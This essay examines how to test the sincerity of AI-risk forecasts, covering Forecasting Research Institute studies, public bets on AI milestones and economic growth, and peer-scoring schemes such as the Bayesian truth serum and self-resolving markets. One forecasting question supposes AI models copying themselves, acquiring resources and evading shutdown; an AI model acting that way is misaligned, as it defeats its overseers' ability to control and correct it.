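Suppose a worried view of AI implies an 80% chance that some system will pass a certain test by 2028, and a sceptical view implies a 50% chance. If a system passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the worried view by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. An observer who started at even odds would now give that view a 62% chance of being right, and one who started at 5% would give it 8%. If no system passes, the rule multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the first observer drops from 50% to 29%. Her estimate changes more after a failure than after a pass because the worried view implied that a pass was likely.

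She would need seven such successes in a row to get from even odds to 95%. Even if the worried view is right, a fifth of its predictions will fail, so she should expect to need about 15 questions. The questions would also have to be independent. Most milestones in AI depend on the same models and spending, so one jump in ability can settle ten questions at once and give her little more evidence than a single question would.

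It is harder to tell whether a speaker believes what he says than which view is right, because a bet on the test reveals only his credence that a system will pass it. Suppose two speakers both give that an 80% chance. The first thinks extinction has a 50% chance if a system passes and a 5% chance if none does, so her credence in extinction is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. The second thinks the chances are 1% and 0.1%, so his credence is about 0.8%. They would accept the same bets on the test, so if he claimed in public that the chance of extinction was 41%, his bets would not reveal that he didn't believe it.

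An early event can expose an insincere speaker only if his public position commits him to an unusual probability for that event. The method therefore depends largely on whether worried people and sceptics expect different things to happen in the next few years.

### A joint search for questions that divide the two sides

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the two sides to look for such questions together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Their recruitment began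 with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each participant had to summarise the other's view. The institute paid them by the hour and published their comments under aliases, so they had little to gain outside the project from giving any particular forecast.

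The disputed outcome was an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that for a million years the population stays below a million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events that should change people's minds about that outcome and that would mostly resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for hour-long forecasts. For each question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the event a 35% chance, and would raise her 20% to 28% if the event happened. To be consistent, she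 must lower it to 15.7% if the event doesn't happen, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average 20%.

By the end, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Persuasion accounted for little of this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of the six said they did so because officials and the public had started giving attention to AI risk in those months, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

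The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its power with two participants, aliased as Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the testers find these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If they don't, Blake would barely move and Yael would fall to 19.4%. If the two cases are weighted by how likely the pair think they are, the gap of almost 23 points shrinks by about one point, or roughly 5%, mainly because Yael's estimate would fall if the testers didn't find the abilities.

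We can't expect sceptics to promise much more than that. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would go to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say that their probability of catastrophe had halved, which would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues sensibly treat these questions as a stand-in for whatever evidence would have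 changed those people's minds. They would make a poor basis for a bet about sincerity, though. The concerned group's question would be settled by what five public figures say, and they lose nothing by stating a lower number.

Some popular topics of public debate were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast of AI risk based on whether American economic growth averages 4% a year to 2030, whether AI writes academic reviews and popular apps by itself, or whether the government requires testing before release. The two groups also agreed about much of the longer future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.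 But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. If their disagreement is about timing, it isn't surprising that events by 2030 would do so little to settle it.

Even a sincere promise to change one's mind can be unreliable. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast was that two AI disasters with large and growing death tolls before 2030 would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than if the disasters had not happened, perhaps because some participants expected them to frighten governments into acting. Participants also tended to say that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of policy news. A speaker who says "I'll change my mind if X happens" is making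 another forecast, this one about himself, and it is as easy to make insincerely as a forecast of doom.

The participants' views barely moved in eight weeks, even though they had hardly any audience, which is good evidence that their disagreement was more than a show. They could describe the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the disagreement either. Such stubbornness is common among scholars. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

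### Do the more accurate forecasters worry more?

A speaker's record on early events could also help show how far to trust him about later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute had data to check this from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and produced the median extinction forecasts quoted earlier. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

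By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
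| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so badly. If the four results were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65. But one wave of progress in language models produced all four, so they aren't independent, and the true factor may be closer to 4 than to 65.

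Outside AI, expecting faster change did not make the experts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

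The correlations between people's scores on short-term forecasts and their long-term estimates of extinction risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither worried speakers nor sceptics can point to good short-term forecasts as proof that they should be trusted about 2100. But with only 38 questions, many about things that change slowly, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

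In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when the result was less likely to embarrass them. That would be self-deception, or at least indulgence, more than lying. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were being perfectly careful. They expect the danger to arrive once AI is much more capable than people, so they have no reason to make strange forecasts about the next two years. Short-term questions can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because both predict ordinary answers.

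### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, ran into the same shortage of questions when they debated the future of AI in late 2021. Christiano expected fast but fairly smooth progress, with plenty of visible economic change before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected something more abrupt. After a long search, they found only a few near-term events on which they disagreed. One was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by the 2025 contest. They staked credit instead of money, with Christiano putting the chance at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

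In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which is consistent with Christiano's forecast of a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

If the stated probabilities are taken at face value, the result favours Yudkowsky by 16% to 8%, a factor of two. Christiano had described this stake in advance as one bit of credit, which is also a factor of two. If the models had failed, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, so he had much less to win than to lose. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky won because he had given it the higher probability. The superforecasters in the tournament had given it a lower probability than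 either of them.

In 2022 Christiano wrote down what he would conclude if he lost the bet, which few speakers do. He said he might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said a loss would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suggest that his own error bars were too narrow. Yudkowsky could fairly claim about that much from a win. His central belief is that superintelligence will kill everyone, and a model solving five hard problems in geometry and number theory is weak evidence for or against that. The bet was also between two people who were both worried about AI. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, which most people would find terrifying.

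In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam two months later. Caplan was wrong about how quickly AI would improve, but he kept betting against the end of the world. These positions are consistent because an AI that does well on economics exams would not necessarily cause human extinction.

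### Feast or famine by 2044

Caplan's longest bet on AI is with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is unsure whether the result will be wonderful or dreadful. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

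At those stakes, a person who values money equally in every outcome should take Karnofsky's side if he thinks the chance of feast or famine is above one in six. Karnofsky's claim is bold, because he believes his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history. For a feast, output would have to quadruple in 20 years, which requires growth of about 7.2% a year. At an ordinary 3%, output would grow by a factor of 1.8, so the world of 2044 would be more than twice as rich after a feast as after ordinary growth. If an extra dollar would then be worth half as much to Karnofsky, and feast were the only way to win, he would need to think its chance was at least 29%. If famine were the only way to win, and a dollar would then be worth twice as much to him, a 9% chance would be enough.

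Putting feast and famine on the same side of the bet fairly expresses what Karnofsky thinks, but it means his acceptance doesn't show how much he fears AI. Someone who expected a golden age and saw no danger should take the same side. The terms also cancel the payment if either man dies before it is due, so nobody would be paid after extinction or a famine that killed one of them.

Caplan judges the bet, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If autonomous AIs were building vast quantities of things in outer space for reasons of their own, statistical offices might not count it, but Caplan has agreed that he would. If he can't serve, the economist Alex Tabarrok will name the winner, with two others next in line. The bet relies on Caplan's honesty, though "plausible" is a standard that favors Karnofsky,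 and Caplan has a long betting record to protect. An official statistic would remove his discretion, but it would more likely be wrong in the strange cases Karnofsky has in mind.

Betting on an earlier event would not remove the problem of near misses. One reader of the announcement joked that AI might stop at 3.99 times, as in Caplan's bet on the European Union. Caplan bet that no large member would leave before 2020, and he won because Britain left on 31 January 2020. Yet most people would say that his opponent had shown some foresight.

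The adversarial collaboration suggests that a clear win for Karnofsky might not bring worriers and sceptics any closer to agreement about the risk of catastrophe. One of its longer-term questions was whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, which makes it an excellent subject for a bet. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would push a typical pair further apart than any other question except the one about the five safety researchers changing their minds. Participants interpreted such growth differently, even when they were on the same side. One concerned participant said he would become less worried after such a year, because humanity would have lived through the arrival of very powerful AI.

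### Marking one's own forecasts

Most speakers never make a formal bet, but many make predictions that they or their followers later score. The most discussed recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but estimated that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, they had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on a well-known test of fixing real software bugs, and the best new models that August scored about 75%. At 65% of the pace, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in about the spring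 of 2029.

To their credit, the forecasters published a grade that showed them behind their own schedule. Speakers who expected AI to stall have seldom graded their own predictions. But people who grade themselves decide which sentences count as predictions and how much weight each one gets. The 65% is an average over measures the forecasters chose, and a different selection would have given a different number.

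Even when the descriptive predictions are marked honestly, a correct one may not be evidence for the forecaster's view. The scenario correctly described the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, but most sceptics would have said the same, so by Bayes' rule its success barely changes the odds between the two views. A forecaster can get nine out of ten predictions right and deserve no credit for them if the other side expected the same nine results. To judge how strongly a correct prediction supports one side, we need the probability that the other side gave it beforehand. The tournament recorded those probabilities, but scenarios don't.

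We also need the forecaster's own probability. Forecasters can sincerely think a scenario is more likely than any other single scenario and still think it will probably not happen. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the key developments was 2028, and some of his co-authors' were later. If 2027 passes without those developments, that will count against their forecasts, but less than readers would expect from the title.

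Executives' predictions are often harder to score. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. In October he said that this was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Listeners who thought he had meant all code everywhere considered him clearly wrong. He had never said whose code he meant, so he could have been sincere both times, and so could a critic who called the prediction a miss. To bet on the prediction, he and a critic would have had to agree on a measure in March.

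### When the warning works

Most warnings are meant to change what happens, which makes them awkward to bet on. Suppose a speaker thinks that AI has a 30% chance of causing a named disaster by 2030 if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they pass a licensing law. She thinks the law has a 10% chance if she keeps quiet and a 40% chance if she speaks out. Her credence in the disaster is 27.5% if she keeps quiet,

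0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%,

and 20% if she speaks out,

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

If she had bought 1,000 one-dollar tickets on the disaster for 25 cents each, giving her speech would reduce their expected value from $275 to $200, so the bet meant to prove her sincerity would give her a $75 incentive to stay silent. If she speaks anyway, and the law passes and no disaster follows, she loses the whole $250 and her opponent can say that he was right.

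One of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration cut his estimate from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because the change in public opinion had made a slowdown of AI research more likely. An observer who saw only the two numbers might have thought he had lost confidence in the arguments. Similarly, Colbourn will owe Grilo €20,000 both if AI was never dangerous and if the campaign that received Grilo's €10,000 helps to stop it.

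People still argue about the "millennium bug" for this reason. Experts warned in the 1990s that computers would fail at the start of 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. One of the sceptics in the collaboration cited it as a case of doom-laden theory that came to nothing, while many of the programmers who did the work believe they prevented a disaster. The sceptics have a decent argument, because countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures. Even that comparison may not be possible for AI, since a worldwide disaster would also hit the countries that had regulated.

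A worried speaker could instead bet on the protective policy itself. Suppose she gives a moratorium on large AI projects a 10% chance, and expects to be alive to enjoy her winnings with a probability of 90% if it passes and 40% if it doesn't. By the formula for a bettor's highest price, she should pay up to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 20 cents

for a ticket that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes, although she thinks it only 10% likely to pay. Someone with the same view of politics and no fear of AI would stop at 10 cents. In principle her extra 10 cents measure her fear. In practice an observer can't tell her from a calm person who thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance. She might also want money more if the moratorium fails, to go on campaigning, and this would push her price back down. And anyone who took the other side of a large bet would have a reason to lobby against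 the policy.

### Calling the bet off

The more direct remedy is to make the bet conditional. The two sides agree that if the licensing law passes, the bet is void and everyone gets their money back. De Finetti used bets of this kind to define conditional probability. Let *x* be the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens without the law, and that the seller refunds if the law passes. Our speaker, who has now given her speech, expects to collect the dollar with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and to get her *x* back with probability 0.4. The price is fair to her when

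*x* = 0.18 + 0.4*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.30. This is the figure in her warning, the chance of disaster if governments do nothing. She no longer loses by being persuasive, because the bet disappears if she succeeds.

Voiding the bet makes it a weaker test of what she believes, because she expects to lose less by misstating it. If she states 50% when she believes 30%, the quadratic rule on a $1,000 scale would cost her $40 on average. With a 40% chance that the forecast is void, it costs her $24. A speaker who was almost sure that the law would pass could state almost any probability for a world without it and expect to lose very little.

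The parties also have to define what counts as a change in policy. A weak law, a voluntary agreement between companies or a customer boycott might each reduce the danger somewhat. If any of these voids the bet, it will hardly ever pay out, but if none does, the worried side can complain that people partly heeded its warning.

A conditional price is also easy to misread as a claim about cause and effect. Suppose a speaker thinks that a licensing law would halve the risk, but that legislators will pass it only if there is a serious accident, and will always pass it then. She puts the risk after an accident at 40% without the law and 20% with it, and the risk if there is no accident at 5%. She would therefore pay 20 cents for a bet that holds only if the law passes, and 5 cents for one that holds only if it doesn't. A reader could easily conclude that she thinks licensing raises the risk. When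 Rosenberg and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts, they concluded that most participants were treating an event such as a new regulation partly as evidence of how bad things had become, so they drew few conclusions about whether the policies would help.

The harder problem is that the earlier event either happens or doesn't, so we never see what would have followed otherwise. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 9% if there is an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months before 2030, and at about 22% if there isn't. Whichever happens, the other forecast can't be tested. Similarly, an executive's claim that regulation would lead to disaster, by handing the lead to a reckless rival, can't be tested if the regulation never passes.

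This matters most when the forecasts decide the policy. Suppose an official will pass a law if it reduces the risk by at least ten percentage points. An advocate believes the risk is 20% without the law and 15% with it, a reduction of only five points. She tells the official 40% and 15%, so he passes the law. Her false forecast, for a world without the law, is then void and never scored. Her forecast for a world with the law was honest, and she will get a good score for it.

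The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to restore the incentive to be honest. The official has to leave some of the decision to chance, so that every option has a positive probability, and increase the payment for the unlikely options to match. If he used a lottery that passed the law with probability 95% and rejected it with probability 5%, he would multiply the payment for forecasts about a world without the law by 20. The advocate's 20-point lie would then cost her $40 on average on the $1,000 scale, the same as if he were certain to test her forecast. The method suits a company choosing between two advertisements, but a government that believed a law would prevent a catastrophe could hardly justify a 5% chance of rejecting it to find out whether its advisers were honest.

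## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Even Chen's lottery couldn't reward honest forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. *Peer scoring* doesn't depend on the outcome. A sponsor asks several people the same question and pays each according to how her answer compares with the others'. The sponsor can pay them the same afternoon, so impatience and doubts about living to spend the money no longer affect a speaker's answer.

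The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer. In 2004 the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned this into a game that showed two strangers the same picture and rewarded them if they typed the same label. It was a cheap way to label pictures, but it discouraged players from using anything only they knew. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species, as Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 peer-scoring schemes.

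### Predicting another reviewer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The scheme relies on the fact that a person's own impression is evidence of what others are likely to think.

Lehmann gives the example of a journal editor who asks reviewers whether to publish a paper. Everyone knows that 20% of submitted papers are good, and that a reviewer likes 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Before reading a paper, she would expect another reviewer to like it with probability

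0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%.

If she likes it, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is good rises to 50%, and the chance that another reviewer will like it rises to 25%. If she dislikes it, both chances are about 14%.

The reviewer only has to say "publish" or "reject". The editor treats "publish" as a forecast of a 25% chance that a second reviewer will say "publish", and "reject" as a forecast of a 14% chance. He scores the forecast by the quadratic rule against what the second reviewer says. If the second reviewer is honest, the first does best by being honest too. With the fee and the scale both at $100, a reviewer who liked the paper but said "reject" would earn $1.15 less on average than if she had said "publish".

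But if all the reviewers agree to reject everything, the editor scores a forecast of 14% against a certain rejection and pays each of them $98. They would average only $87 if they were all honest, so they can earn more by ignoring the papers.

People do find such opportunities. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game many times, showing them the possible earnings. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid them more. A control group that received a flat fee, and so had no financial reason to be honest, was more truthful. Lehmann cautions that repetition made it easy to learn to collude, and that telling the truth took no effort in this game, whereas a good forecast takes work.

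Peer scoring may be better at getting people to make an effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and let them earn more clues by doing extra unpaid tasks. People whose pay depended on other participants' guesses did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people who bet on the box itself.

### The surprisingly common answer

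An editor who uses peer prediction has to know how often papers are good and how reviewers judge them. Prelec's method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) doesn't require this knowledge. It asks each person for their own answer and an estimate of how many others will give each answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. According to Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), the method relies on people's tendency to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves.

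The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates. A separate payment rewards accurate estimates.

Suppose a sponsor asks a large group of AI researchers whether the chance of extinction by AI this century is above 10%. Before considering their own views, they all believe that the share of researchers who privately think so is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. A researcher who privately thinks "yes" can treat her own view as evidence for the larger share. By Bayes' rule, she gives it an 80% chance and expects 34% of the group to say yes. A researcher who thinks "no" expects 22%.

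If 40% say yes, the geometric mean of the estimates is 26.2%. "Yes" is then surprisingly common and scores ln(40/26.2), or 0.42, while "no" scores −0.20. If only 10% say yes, "yes" scores −0.83 and "no" scores 0.16. Before seeing the results, a researcher can expect these average scores.

| What she privately thinks | If she answers "yes" | If she answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
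| No | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of researcher do best by being honest if the others are honest, even though the worried one expects to be in the minority.

Researchers who use the truth serum seldom explain this to participants. They only say that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the *intimidation method*. It often works. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, one group offered 77% of their earnings as a hypothetical donation, a second gave 44% as a real one, and a third, answering hypothetically under the truth serum, offered 47%. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in 2010. 81% of students said they would vote for a donation, 40% did so when the vote was real, and 66% said they would under the truth serum. Only women and inexperienced participants became more honest.

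As Lehmann points out, these studies mostly test whether people believe the researcher's promise. The participants didn't know the formula, so they would presumably have behaved the same way if the researchers had never used it. But Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment in which people saw their scores but heard no promise, and these people gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. This is some evidence that the formula itself works.

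The promise can also be untrue. In a 2019 study, Zhou and colleagues used the truth serum to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. For oil in Australia, forecasts that the price would rise by 11–25% or by 51% or more earned high scores, but a forecast of 26–50% lost points. An expert who expected a rise of 26–50% would have scored higher by reporting either of the other two ranges.

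### Two panels that predict each other

The truth serum needs many participants and a short list of possible answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for small panels and numerical forecasts. The sponsor recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams that work separately, and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The sponsor can ask what would happen with and without a law, assuming that the law would take effect immediately and everything else would stay the same. Neither forecast becomes void, and the forecasters don't have to guess what sort of crisis would lead to such a law.

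Scoring forecasts against other forecasts is supposed to reward accuracy because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* puts it, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all name the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero to save effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they all chose, none of them would gain by being the only one to change it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can be sure of matching her only by doing it too. The argument also assumes that everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same number.

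Karger and colleagues admit that the method is "not knave-proof". A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased has an incentive to copy that bias, and one who knows something the other team doesn't has an incentive to leave it out. To reduce bias, they would choose forecasters whose past probabilities proved reliable. To make private knowledge less of a problem, they would use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A confidential test result at an AI company is harder to find than an obscure article, so an employee who had seen one would have more reason to leave it out of her forecast.

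Their main experiment gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, some for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said, and the rest had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. Lehmann objects that the experiment didn't have two similar teams predict each other. The participants were predicting the forecasts of people they had good reason to think better informed than themselves, so it made sense to guess what was true. Many people who worry about AI don't regard superforecasters as better informed on that subject, so the result may not apply to them.

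In a second study, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but we can't check whether they were right about policies that the government didn't adopt. A 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues is more encouraging for AI risk because it concerned unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made them more accurate than simply asking them, by about as much as the Brier score did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risks such as AI.

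### A market that ends at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies peer scoring to a kind of prediction market. Forecasters take part one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what she knows and states a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability α of ending. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns money for improving on the previous forecast, with the final forecast used in place of the outcome.

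If a forecaster moves the probability from *p* to *q*, and the final forecast is *f*, she receives

*b*[*f* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

This is what she would earn on average in Hanson's market if the event had probability *f*. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a *cross-entropy* payment, after a standard measure of how badly one probability forecast fits another. Suppose *b* is $1,000 and she raises the forecast from 5% to 20%. She then gains $296 if the final forecast is 30% and loses $94 if it is 5%.

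The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so his own should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. The gap of *k* people keeps a forecaster from influencing the person whose forecast decides her pay, because the independent information of the people in between dilutes her influence. If the next forecaster decided her pay, she could exaggerate to make him more certain, since the rule pays more when two people agree on a confident forecast than on a doubtful one. In a simple case, where each forecaster has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, a gap of six is enough by the paper's formula. With α at 1%, such a market would last for 100 forecasts on average and pay the last six forecasters the flat fee.

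Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so a forecaster does best by being honest if she expects everyone else to be. If they all repeat the same number instead, nobody improves on the previous forecast and nobody earns anything. The proof assumes that

- forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another;
- they share a *common prior*, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had the same information;
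- different private information leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew;
- their pieces of information are independent of one another once we know the outcome;
- nobody's information is extremely strong or almost worthless.

They call for experiments on their design. Lehmann describes tests only of simpler self-resolving markets that pay out according to their own closing or average price. In a 2020 experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to trade on the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so many may not have known that the two kinds of market differed. In 2012 Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using only 78 people. The three designs did slightly worse, and on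 yes-or-no questions they were no better than chance.

Lehmann also doubts, on theoretical grounds, that markets that pay the closing price give traders a reason to be accurate. Such a market is a bubble with no underlying value, so traders have no reason to be accurate unless they think the others will be, perhaps because people prefer telling the truth. He concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business yet, and that simply asking people mostly works fine.

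### Believing 20% and saying 1%

Suppose a speaker believes AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction this century but expects the reference forecaster to say 1%. If the sponsor deducts $1,000 times the squared difference between the two forecasts from her pay, she expects to lose $36 by saying 20% and nothing by saying 1%. Her best answer under the cross-entropy payment is also whatever she expects the reference forecaster to say.

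In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, a speaker who believes the chance is 20% could never expect the reference forecaster to say 1%. He starts from the same prior as she does and knows everything she knows and more, so if she expected him to conclude 1%, she would already have reason to believe 1% herself. Her best guess of his forecast is therefore always her own credence. Outside the model, she can believe 20% and expect him to say 1% only if she thinks he is biased, lacks some of her information, or would interpret the same information differently.

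Speakers on AI often think this about one another. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior can't disagree once they all know one another's estimates, and all know that they know them. Yet the adversarial collaboration ended with the sceptics' median at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. The participants may not have been perfectly rational, and it also seems very unlikely that they shared a prior.

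If a self-resolving market drew equally from these two camps, and the last forecasters reported their own beliefs, everyone else should expect a final forecast of about 10% on average. A concerned participant who believed 20% and a sceptic who believed 0.12% would both do best by answering 10%, even though their beliefs differed by a factor of about 170. On the $1,000 scale, the concerned participant would lose $36 on average by answering honestly, and the sceptic would lose $351.

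If reciprocal scoring required each camp to predict the other's median, and each expected the other to answer honestly, the sceptics would say 20% and the concerned group 0.12%. If each camp then realised what the other was doing, they could settle on any number, such as 5%, and both earn the full payment.

### Coordination and public positions

Members of one camp can coordinate more easily than Gao's online workers did, since many of them read the same forums and know one another. Suppose a group of advocates agrees to forecast 50%. The first member to forecast in a self-resolving market raises the forecast from 5% to 50%, and earns $830 on the $1,000 scale if the final forecaster is also a member and keeps to the agreement. The members who receive the flat fee lose no money by helping. A group of sceptics could do the same by agreeing on 0.1%.

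The advocates might not need an agreement. If everyone knows that safety researchers tend to say "at least 10%", a newcomer who expects another safety researcher to decide her pay can say 10% without having thought about it. The paid answers could then signal group identity, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect some public answers do.

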